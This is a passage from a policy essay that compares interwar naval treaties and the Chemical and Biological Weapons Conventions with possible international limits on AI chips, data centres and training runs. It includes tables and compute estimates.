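The agreement reached at London in 1930 also counts against the American argument. The same three powers set separate totals for the two kinds of cruiser. The United States received 180,000 tons of cruisers with the heavier guns, against 146,800 for Britain, while Britain received 192,200 tons of the lighter kind, against 143,500 for the United States. Britain still had all its liners, but they did not prevent an agreement once each side could have more of the cruisers it preferred.

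### What the converted ships could do

The Second World War tested these claims. The table compares the best-known conversions with a purpose-built British battleship. "Months of work" is the time from when the navy took over the ship to when it entered service, unless otherwise noted.

| Ship | Civilian origin | Months of work | Speed (knots) | Armour | Main armament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawalpindi (Britain) | Passenger liner of 1925 | About 2, from August 1939 | 17 | None | Eight 6-inch guns |
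| Jervis Bay (Britain) | Passenger liner of 1922 | About 2, from August 1939 | 15 | None | Seven 6-inch guns |
| Junyo (Japan) | Unfinished liner | 15, February 1941 to May 1942 | About 25 | Thin steel around machinery and magazines | About 50 aircraft |
| Hiyo (Japan) | Unfinished liner | 17, February 1941 to July 1942 | About 25 | As Junyo | About 50 aircraft |
| Long Island (United States) | Cargo ship | 3, March to June 1941 | About 17 | None | About 20 aircraft |
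| Bogue (United States) | Unfinished cargo ship | 12 from laying the keel, October 1941 to September 1942 | 18 | None | About 24 aircraft |
| For comparison: King George V (Britain) | None; built as a battleship | 47 from laying the keel, January 1937 to December 1940 | 28 | Up to about 15 inches | Ten 14-inch guns |

Rawalpindi and Jervis Bay were armed merchant cruisers, the kind of ship the Americans had worried about at Geneva. Britain put about fifty of them into service and lost fifteen. They could do some of a cruiser's work. In October 1939, Rawalpindi stopped a German tanker between Greenland and Iceland, whose crew sank it to avoid capture. An armed liner on such a patrol freed a real cruiser for other duties, which is the more sensible version of the American argument.

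But on 23 November 1939, Rawalpindi met the German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau south-east of Iceland. She fought for about forty minutes and hit Scharnhorst once, with little effect. The Germans sank her and killed 238 of her crew. Jervis Bay was the only escort of a convoy of 37 merchant ships when the German warship Admiral Scheer found it on 5 November 1940. Her captain steered straight for Admiral Scheer, which had 11-inch guns, while the convoy scattered. Jervis Bay lasted less than half an hour, but most of the convoy got away.

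Jellicoe's judgement was too sweeping, however. On 19 November 1941, the German raider Kormoran, a converted cargo ship with six 5.9-inch guns, sank the Australian cruiser Sydney with all 645 people aboard. Kormoran was posing as a Dutch merchant ship, and Sydney had come within about a mile to check. At that distance, the cruiser's armour and better gunnery gave her little advantage. Kormoran also sank from the damage she received. This was the exception Jellicoe had made for German raiders. A converted ship could beat a cruiser if it passed for a civilian ship until it opened fire, so the danger came more from its being hard to distinguish at close range than from the quality of the conversion.

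Conversions into aircraft carriers worked much better. A carrier fights with aircraft, so it needs no heavy guns and can manage with little armour. It needs a long flat deck and a lot of space inside, and a large liner has both.

The Japanese carriers Junyo and Hiyo began as civilian liners designed for conversion. The navy paid around 60 per cent of their cost and in return specified features that would make conversion easier: stronger decks, more height between decks, and room for hangars and aircraft lifts. Article XIV of the Washington Treaty had banned this sort of preparation, but the treaty had expired by the time the shipyards laid the keels in 1939, and Japan had not joined the treaty that replaced it.

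In October 1942, aircraft from Junyo attacked the American carriers Enterprise and Hornet in the Battle of the Santa Cruz Islands. Hiyo missed the battle because a fire had damaged her machinery. American aircraft sank Hiyo in June 1944, while Junyo survived the war, badly damaged. Both were useful ships, but Japan's purpose-built carrier Shokaku was about nine knots faster and carried some twenty more aircraft. Even after years of preparation, converting the two ships took more than a year of work.

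During the treaty years, Japan prepared to convert naval auxiliaries as well as merchant ships into carriers. In 1934 and 1935, the navy laid down two fast support ships, Tsurugizaki and Takasaki, that it could finish as oilers, submarine tenders or small carriers. Each later needed about a year of work to become a carrier. A navy that wanted to hide a reserve of carriers had more control over its own auxiliaries than over a shipping company's liners, and the treaties exempted many auxiliaries from the tonnage totals.

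Long Island took three months to convert, but it was small and slow, and the Navy used it for most of the war to train pilots and ferry aircraft. Bogue, one of a larger class of escort carriers built on cargo-ship hulls, sank about a dozen submarines together with its escorting destroyers. American yards produced more than a hundred escort carriers, most on merchant hulls or hulls of merchant design. They provided air cover in the middle of the Atlantic, where land-based aircraft had long been unable to reach the convoys.

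A country with large shipyards, then, could turn civilian hulls into a decisive advantage against submarines. But escort carriers were in great danger near heavy warships. In October 1944, a Japanese force of battleships and cruisers surprised six of them off the Philippine island of Samar. The carriers were too slow to escape and too lightly built to fight. Japanese gunfire sank one, Gambier Bay. The other five survived the encounter because their aircraft and a handful of small escorts attacked so fiercely that the Japanese admiral withdrew. Soon afterwards, a suicide aircraft sank one of the five, St. Lo.

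### Why no liner became a battleship

The reply to the sceptics depends on distinguishing these ships from the ones the treaty capped. Conversion could produce patrol ships within weeks and carriers within months or a little over a year, at lower quality, but it could not produce a battleship.

The structure of a liner made it impractical to convert into a battleship. Armour made up roughly a third of the battleship King George V's weight, and her builders had planned the rest of the hull around it. Her main gun turrets each weighed many hundreds of tons and sat on an armoured cylinder that ran down through several decks to the magazines. Much of a liner's internal space is high above the waterline, where that much weight could make the ship capsize. To solve these problems, an owner would have had to take the liner apart and build a different ship.

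The 1922 limit was safe from Britain's merchant fleet for two reasons. Building battleships in secret would have taken years, which gave rivals time to notice. Converting many liners at the outbreak of war would have taken only weeks, but it could not have changed the balance between battle fleets.

Whether civilian assets threaten a treaty therefore depends as much on the quality of the converted asset as on the speed of conversion. Rawalpindi was converted very quickly but posed no threat to a capital-ship treaty. A data centre that switches from permitted to forbidden work keeps all of its processing power, so on this point the naval precedent is less reassuring than the reply suggests.

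### Did the treaties succeed because they chose battleships?

Battleships were a good choice to limit, at least on paper, because they were the hardest warships to improvise. The limits on them held for as long as the treaties were in force. Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, notes that Japan completed no new battleship during the fifteen-year building holiday. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, as the rules allowed, and laid the first keel of its giant Yamato-class ships in 1937, after the limits had lapsed. Those ships therefore did not violate the treaty, though they are often cited as an example of cheating.

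The cheating that did occur was mostly marginal. Hoffman mentions Japanese cruisers that exceeded their declared weight by as much as 3,000 tons, and two American carriers, Lexington and Saratoga, that were over their limit by a similar amount. The carriers also illustrate that the best ship to convert was another warship. The United States had begun building them as battlecruisers, and Article IX allowed each power to convert into carriers two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

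A lack of civilian uses, though, does not by itself make a weapon easy to limit. Submarines had no civilian uses, as the British pointed out in 1921. Yet Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report as New Zealand's delegate, records that the proposal to abolish them failed. It failed because other governments wanted submarines.

The failure to limit submarines also prevented limits on other warships. According to Salmond, Britain refused to limit its cruisers and destroyers as long as submarines existed. In the First World War, it had needed at least 3,000 vessels, many of them fishing boats that the navy had taken over, to deal with an average of nine or ten German submarines off its coasts at any one time. Submarines were no less convertible by 1930, but the powers did agree to limit them that year. The treaty text on NavWeaps sets a maximum of 2,000 tons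 for each submarine, with a few exceptions.

Carriers also fit the theory badly. They were the most convertible of the major warships, yet the 1922 treaty capped their total tonnage at 135,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. The powers agreed on these totals without much difficulty, perhaps because few navies yet cared about carriers. Hoffman finds that the American navy put carriers last in its budget requests and that in 1936 it was still more than 50,000 tons below its limit.

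Politics explains much of the naval record that convertibility does not. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) attributes the treaty to voters and finance ministers who wanted to stop paying for battleships, and to fear of what American shipyards could build. The British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, thought that Japan was "simply not up to" a race with the United States. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, Japan accepted its lower ratio in return for a freeze on fortifications in the western Pacific, because the freeze would make it harder for an American fleet to operate there.

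Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, goes further and argues that the treaty largely ratified cuts governments had already decided to make. In a passage he quotes, Katō said he had "no chance" of completing Japan's planned fleet and was looking for an opportunity to scrap it. Costlow may understate the treaty's effect. The United States gave up fifteen capital ships still under construction, on which it had already spent 332 million dollars by Salmond's account. But Costlow is right that the governments did not need much persuading.

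Economic pressure explains why governments wanted a limit, and it would have applied to any expensive weapon. They could trust the limit and leave merchant shipping almost alone because of the nature of the battleship. If liners had been convertible into battleships, the powers would have needed to cap liners too, and no one could have answered the American complaint at Geneva.

After the treaty limited battleships, navies raced to build cruisers instead. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, against 155,000 for the United States, according to Hoffman. Costlow cites historians who say that Japan intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships. Naval architects treated the treaty's maximum for a cruiser as a target, much as chip designers have since built products to fit just inside export limits. Navies kept competing despite the treaty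 mainly by building ships that everyone recognised as warships, and only to a small extent through the merchant fleet.

The more serious gap in the treaty was aircraft. Salmond wrote in 1922 that the treaty restricted the battleship but left free "the most formidable enemy which that ship may have to encounter". In 1941, as Maurer and Maurer point out, the main targets of the Japanese aircraft that opened the Pacific war were the battleships that the treaties had regulated. The powers had been able to limit battleships despite dual use, but dual use was one reason they did not limit aircraft, which made battleships obsolete.

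## How the Chemical Weapons Convention regulates civilian chemicals

Civilian chemicals are easier to turn into weapons than ocean liners were to turn into battleships. A pesticide plant can make some of the ingredients of nerve gas, and the chlorine that waterworks use can also be used as a weapon. Governments nevertheless agreed in 1993 on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons completely but allows the chemical industry to keep operating.

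Some advocates of an AI treaty treat the Convention as a template. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that the Convention works even where harmful uses are hard to tell from legitimate ones and producers can easily conceal what they make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also draws lessons from the Convention's lists and inspections, but warns that every such analogy has significant limits. The Convention's definition of a weapon covers much more than its inspections do, so its usefulness as a template depends largely on which part advocates want to copy.

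### A ban that depends on purpose

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Convention. Article II counts any toxic chemical, or any precursor used to make one, as a prohibited chemical weapon by default. Chemicals intended for a permitted purpose are exempt "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion.

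The Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for four purposes. The first is peaceful work in industry, farming, research or medicine. The second is protection against toxic chemicals, so a defence laboratory may make a small amount of nerve agent to test gas masks. The third is military use that doesn't depend on the chemicals' toxicity, as with some rocket fuels. The fourth is law enforcement, including riot control.

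Manufacturers use thiodiglycol, for example, as a solvent in inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas. An ink maker that buys five tonnes a year and sells a matching amount of ink holds the chemical legally. If the owner sells the same drums to an army that wants them for mustard gas, they become chemical weapons, even though the chemical is unchanged. If the ink maker buys 500 tonnes instead, the exception no longer applies, even if the company says all of it is for ink, because the quantity doesn't fit the business. The type of chemical must also fit the stated purpose, so a company that claims to be researching solvents can't justify having a tank of finished mustard gas.

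Intent is hard to prove, but outsiders can measure the types and quantities of chemicals. The types-and-quantities test works for thiodiglycol because demand for ink roughly limits how much of it an honest ink maker needs.

The criterion also covers poisons that are not on the Convention's lists, such as epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. In February 2026, five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with it. The OPCW's head replied in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to kill, whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory.

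The same substance can also be legal in one setting and illegal in another. Police may fire the tear gas CS at rioters, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare. OPCW experts have confirmed CS in samples from the battlefield in Ukraine, and the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accuses Russia of using such agents there.

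### What the inspectors check

The criterion defines what is illegal, but inspectors could not check every toxic chemical, since even household bleach is toxic. The Convention therefore has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare each year. Governments must also declare large plants that produce unlisted organic chemicals, because many of those plants could switch to making more dangerous ones.

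| Category | Example | Yearly output or use that a state must declare | Yearly amount at which routine inspections start | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no civilian use | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Almost any, though some laboratories may make up to 100 grams undeclared | All declared plants | 11 |
| Schedule 2: limited civilian use | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 49 |
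| Schedule 3: large civilian use | Phosgene, an ingredient of plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 130 |

The ink maker with five tonnes would appear in its government's declaration but would not be routinely inspected. Ten tonnes of thiodiglycol could become a little more than ten tonnes of mustard gas, about 1 per cent by weight of the chemical agents Syria declared in 2013. So the thresholds are suited to finding military programmes, but a terrorist's workshop would fall below them. A few of the more toxic chemicals on Schedule 2 have much lower thresholds.

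Inspectors at a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals check that its activities match its declaration, that nobody has diverted material and that no Schedule 1 chemical is present. They can take samples and compare purchases with stocks and finished products. *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Standfield, 2021) explains that companies won rules on confidentiality and "managed access", which allows a site to restrict what inspectors see.

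Most inspections now take place at plants that make no listed chemical. India's national authority for the Convention, NACWC, counts 383 industry inspections in the country between 1997 and June 2024. None of those before 2003 were at plants in the unlisted category, but these plants have accounted for more than half of inspections in every year since 2012 except 2021. A regime that relied only on lists would have become less useful as factories grew more flexible.

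The Convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. Diplomat Magazine (2015) reported that the OPCW carried out its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015. It carried out 200 more in 39 countries in 2025 and planned 210 for 2026. Several thousand plants qualify for inspection, so many go years without one, and the system depends more on the chance of a visit than on constant monitoring.

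The convention's clearest achievement is the destruction of declared stocks. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to NACWC, and workers in Kentucky destroyed the last of it, an American rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023. Inspections may now be at risk. In November 2026 the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News reported that the United States had not paid most of its yearly contribution of about 17 million euros, and that the OPCW might have to suspend some monitoring in 2027.

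### Chlorine, Novichok and undeclared weapons

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. By July 2025, OPCW investigators had examined 74 alleged incidents and found that chemical weapons were used or probably used in 20 of them, according to Israel National News' *Syria alleges Israeli strikes disrupting chemical weapons inspections*. At Douma in 2018, the Syrian air force dropped two cylinders of chlorine, killing 43 people.

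Chlorine is not on any of the convention's schedules. Cities need it to clean drinking water, and because it is an element, the rules on organic chemicals don't cover it. The general-purpose criterion made it illegal to drop chlorine cylinders on Douma and gave investigators a legal basis for blaming the Syrian government, but it did not stop the government from obtaining chlorine. In principle, the test of quantities also covers chlorine, but a few cylinders are hard to notice within a country's normal consumption.

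Syria also hid traditional chemical weapons. It declared 26 sites, and the OPCW believes there may be another 100, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Inspectors had noticed gaps in the declaration for eleven years, but they gained much better access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria has since destroyed 42 of the bombs under OPCW supervision. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that these were empty casings designed to carry chemical agents.

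Even a cooperative government can lose track of suspicious items. The OPCW asked the new Syrian authorities to safeguard 75 suspicious cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, but the cylinders were gone when its team arrived in January 2026. Officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

The schedules have also lagged behind the development of new agents. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed decades earlier. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The attack was illegal under the general-purpose criterion, but members did not add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 until November 2019. After Navalny survived a poisoning in August 2020, the OPCW found a closely related agent that even the new entries did not cover.

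A member with suspicions of this kind can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused country has no right to refuse, although it may limit what inspectors see. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. As written, this provision is far more intrusive than anything the naval powers accepted.

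There is no public record of any government ever requesting a challenge inspection, although the OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) notes that staff still train to carry one out. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused country can claim that they have cleared it. The accused country may also retaliate by requesting an inspection itself.

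The United States imposed sanctions in June 2025 over the alleged use of chemical weapons by Sudan's army, and a later media investigation found strong evidence of chlorine attacks, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*. Sudan set up its own inquiry. In March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General said the organization had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more and had no authority to act on its own initiative.

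### The same kind of rule without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a very similar criterion. It forbids biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* recounts that members set up a group of experts, known as VEREX, in 1991 to examine possible verification methods. Members then negotiated over a legally binding system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose American commercial and defence secrets.

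By the time the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, it was clear that the Biological Weapons Convention had failed badly. The Soviet Union was one of the biological treaty's three official custodians, yet it expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

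A purpose test therefore offers little protection if nobody can check it. Even chemical-style inspections might not have exposed Biopreparat. Syria hid weapons from inspectors, and a vaccine plant is harder to judge than an ink factory. A small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, so the amount stored is weak evidence of what the owner plans to do, whereas producing mustard gas for weapons requires tonnes of ingredients.

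A large AI training run needs a great many chips for weeks, much as a chemical arsenal needs bulk ingredients. The finished weights are more like bacteria, because one copy is enough to make as many as the owner wants.

### An equivalent clause for AI

A treaty that copied Article II might contain a clause like this:

> Any AI chip, and any model trained or run on such chips, is a prohibited weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type of model and the amount of computing are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes are (a) commercial, scientific, medical and other peaceful work; (b) protection against attacks that use AI; (c) military work in which AI does not select targets for attack; and (d) law enforcement.

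The Chemical Weapons Convention's default ban covers even bleach, but this draws little objection because the exception for permitted purposes is just as broad. A similar default for AI would cover every chip in every data centre, and would look excessive if read without its exception.

Purpose (c) would be harder to write for an AI treaty. The Convention could allow all military uses that don't depend on toxicity, because toxicity is the property that makes a chemical a weapon. AI has no single property of this kind, so a treaty would have to name the uses it forbids, and target selection is only one candidate. Governments would argue about each use, and any that the treaty didn't name would be legal. The Convention avoids this problem because its general ban on chemical weapons can cover chemicals it doesn't name, such as epibatidine.

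Suppose an army takes a commercial model that recognises objects in images, fine-tunes it on pictures of armoured vehicles and lets it choose targets for attack drones. The clause covers this model because its purpose is forbidden, but does not cover the original model when a farmer uses it to count sheep. A compute threshold would miss the army's version because fine-tuning takes so little processing power.

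The violation would be hard to detect. The army needs few chips for this work and probably owns many more for logistics and intelligence, so the amount of computing is not evidence of a violation. The type of model might be better evidence, but an officer who chooses targets himself could also use a model that recognises tanks to count enemy vehicles. The only difference between the legal system and the illegal one may be whether a person has to approve each strike, and an engineer could change that in minutes. As with chlorine in Syria, the clause would mainly help other governments assign blame after a defector, a leaked log or a captured drone had provided the evidence.

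Suppose a company trains the most capable model yet and intends to sell it to programmers and drug researchers. The purpose is permitted, and a general model is the type of product such a company sells. The comparison with thiodiglycol fails on the amount of computing. Demand for ink limits how much of the solvent an ink maker can plausibly need, but a developer can argue that almost any amount of computing will produce a better model for its customers. It could increase the size of the training run tenfold and still comply.

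Yet this model might be able to find weaknesses in another country's power grid, or help a government design weapons, on the first day someone asked. At a conference in London in October 2026, the American defence official Cassandra Simmons-Brown said that "super intelligent systems", together with automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones, were rapidly lowering the barriers to chemical weapons. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats* quotes her but gives no data for the claim. The Chemical Weapons Convention already forbids anyone to make a nerve agent with a model's help, but neither it nor the new clause would prevent a company with peaceful intentions from building a model that could provide such help.

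The chemical regime has the same gap. Chemists began making epibatidine in laboratories in the 1990s, hoping to find new painkillers, but gave up because a useful dose was too close to a lethal one. Their research complied with the Convention but produced knowledge of how to make a poison deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The gap matters less for chemicals than for AI because a murderer still has to make or obtain the poison and get it to the victim, whereas everyone who copies a stolen or published model gets the full capability that the developer created.

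A purpose test also does little to address accidents. If a model causes serious damage that neither its developer nor its user intended, nobody has held it for a forbidden purpose. This clause would therefore do almost nothing for people who worry mainly about losing control of AI.

### A forbidden purpose and a limited quantity

The naval treaties, by contrast, limited a ship's size regardless of its purpose once they had established that it was a warship. A 40,000-ton battleship would have broken the 35,000-ton limit even if its admiral sincerely believed it would serve only to defend his coast. The two approaches have nearly opposite strengths when applied to the two models above.

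| | Ban on a purpose, as in the chemical treaty | Cap on a quantity, as in the naval treaties |
|---|---|---|
| What other states must prove | That the holder has a forbidden purpose, or more than a permitted one needs | That the total exceeds the limit |
| Fine-tuned targeting model | Illegal but hard to detect | Legal, because it uses too little compute |
| Civilian frontier model | Legal at any size | Illegal above the limit |
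| Burden on honest civilian developers | Declarations and inspections | The same, plus a ceiling on what they can build |

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits chemicals by both purpose and quantity. A country may hold a total of no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals. This cap, much like the one on battleships, applies even to research that everyone agrees is peaceful. The definition of a chemical weapons factory also uses a one-tonne threshold. It covers equipment that produces an unlisted chemical suitable for weapons if the country has no permitted use for more than one tonne of that chemical a year.

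The Convention's cap on Schedule 1 chemicals supports the case for limiting frontier training runs better than the general-purpose criterion does, but governments could accept that cap because hardly anyone wants these chemicals for civilian purposes. Sarin, for example, has no buyers outside a few laboratories. AI companies invest most heavily in frontier models, so an equivalent of Schedule 1 would put the strictest rule on the part of the industry with the most to lose. The Convention does not tightly cap any chemical in high civilian demand. For such chemicals, including phosgene, it relies on declarations and inspections and allows companies to make as much as they can sell.

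### Did the treaty succeed because armies had lost interest?

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls the Convention one of the most successful disarmament treaties despite the problems with Syria and Russia. Its success may owe less to its drafting than to the limited military value of chemical weapons. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, only about 1 per cent of the military dead. Masks and protective suits reduce its effect, and a change of wind can blow it back on the army that released it. By the time governments signed the Convention, the United States and Russia had nuclear weapons and far better conventional ones. The US Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985. On this view, the treaty partly recorded a decision the main owners had already made, as Costlow says of the 1922 naval treaty.

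The violations support this explanation, because the ban failed where chemicals were still useful. Assad's forces used gas against civilians and rebels, most of whom had no protection. Poisoners want a substance that works in tiny doses and leaves few traces. In Ukraine, tear gas can drive soldiers out of a trench and into the open.

But low military value can't fully explain why governments joined the convention. Iraq had used gas to considerable effect against Iranian troops in the 1980s, so governments with similar enemies had a recent reason to want it, and most of them joined anyway. Nor does it explain why governments accepted inspectors, when they could have signed a treaty without inspections, like the one on biological weapons. The United States had also judged biological weapons to be of limited military use when it gave up its own in 1969, but the Soviet Union disagreed and cheated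 on the treaty on a huge scale. Governments can value the same weapon differently, and without inspections each has to guess what the others have concluded.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments accepted inspectors because chemical weapons had a narrow military role. Neither this nor the weapons' low military value is encouraging for an AI treaty, because governments would have more to lose from a ban than they did in 1993, and inspections would reveal more.

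The naval powers faced a similar problem in 1922, when most admirals still thought that battleships decided wars at sea. A ban on battleships would have had little chance, but the powers could accept a cap because each kept a fleet and knew roughly how large its rivals' fleets would be. If governments regard advanced AI as indispensable, they are more likely to accept a cap that leaves each of them a share than a ban on military use.

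## Which components of AI most resemble warships

The component a treaty caps determines whether rivals in AI could know the size of each other's holdings, as the naval powers did. A battleship was enormous and expensive, took about four years to build, and came from one of a few shipyards. Nobody could copy one, and no shipping company could convert a liner into one.

The table applies the same tests to nine components of AI. The grades are judgements, and some could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

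| Component | Size and countability | Cost and build time | Suppliers | Copying and conversion | Likeness to a warship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines and factories | Very large, and few enough to list | Billions of dollars and several years for a factory | A handful | Very hard to copy, but a factory can switch between AI chips and others | High: rivals could count them and would see a new one coming |
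| Large data centres | Visible from space | About 38 billion dollars per gigawatt; under two years | Many builders | Impossible to copy, but can change task almost at once | Medium to high: easy to find, but their size says little about their use |
| Advanced chips | Small; easy to count at the factory and harder afterwards | Tens of thousands of dollars each; months | Five main designers | Hard to copy, but can change task almost at once | Medium: scarce physical objects that smugglers can move |
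| Frontier training runs | An event with no size of its own | 100 million dollars or more; months | A few developers | Developers can split one across sites | Medium to low: each needs many chips for now, but leaves only a file |
| Inference capacity | The same chips, spread more widely | From one server upwards | Many | Much of it can switch to training | Low: it is the ordinary commercial use of AI |
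| Skilled staff | A small group at the top | Years of training; very high pay | A few employers | Can change project in a day | Low: scarce, but free to move |
| Model weights | About a terabyte | Expensive to create, almost free to copy | Anyone with a copy | Minutes to copy | Very low: nobody can count the copies |
| Data | Files of any size | Varies widely | Many | Easy to copy and reuse | Very low: it has no useful unit |
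| Algorithms | Nothing to count | Expensive to discover, cheap to adopt | Anyone who learns the method | Spread by publication or conversation | Very low: nobody can take one back |

### Factories, chips and data centres

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a supply chain in which a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips, and for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and each is about the size of a bus. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so a country would struggle to build a substitute supply chain in secret.

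The chips are small, but companies keep fairly good track of what they sell. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. The H100 was Nvidia's most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second counts as 2.3 H100s.

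The R Street Institute says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, but a chip's specified performance comes close. It is an imperfect measure because a chip's real performance can differ from its specification. Tonnage was also imperfect, and the naval powers had to agree on a definition of standard displacement before they could compare their ships.

The count of AI chips is much less precise than a count of battleships. In most of Epoch AI's estimates, the highest plausible figure is about twice the lowest. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were running. These figures come from earnings reports, analysts and the press, and a treaty that gave inspectors access to factory records could make the count more precise.

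Chips become harder to track once a customer has them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of chips into China, but does not prove it.

Large data centres are the easiest component to see. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts search satellite images for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and fans to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts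 mistook one kind of cooling for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. An owner could therefore exceed a limit by 30 per cent, as some Japanese cruisers did in the 1920s and 1930s, and outside observers could not be sure that it had.

The method also misses many sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 per cent. Most of the rest is probably not secret, because the database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and those smaller than about 100 megawatts. But some buildings are hard to assess from the outside even when analysts know where they are. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious external cooling fans, yet it can house tens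 of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

Data centres also take less time to build than battleships did. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Rivals would still have some warning, since free satellite images show when builders start to clear the land.

The pace of growth could be a bigger problem for negotiators. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. In May 2026 Meta's Prometheus had about 760,000. At that pace, the largest site could grow tenfold during two years of negotiations over a ceiling.

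### A training run in chips and megawatts

How large a training run looks from outside depends on how many chips it needs. Developers measure a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer wants to perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in 90 days on chips that can each do $10^{15}$ operations a second, about the speed of an H100 at 16-bit precision. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the developer needs

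$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{15}\times 0.4\times 90\times 86{,}400}\approx 32{,}000 \text{ chips.}$$

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that a chip rents for 1.50 to 3 dollars an hour, which would put the cost of this run at roughly 100 to 200 million dollars. For the Chinese companies they studied, they also assume a lower utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in the main stages of training. At 20 per cent, the run would need about 64,000 chips. Training at 8-bit precision, as most frontier developers now seem to do, would roughly halve that number.

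Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. Epoch AI's power model suggests adding about 74 per cent for the rest of the server and the network. That brings the total to about 1.2 kilowatts per chip and 39 megawatts for the run. With cooling and electrical losses, the whole facility would draw roughly 47 to 55 megawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a current cluster would need less power for the same run.

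This is a small fraction of what the largest data centres can supply. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic first, at about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware in November 2026. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had about 824, slightly more than the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego uses on average. The run would use less than 4 per cent of New Carlisle's capacity and less than 5 per cent of Abilene's.

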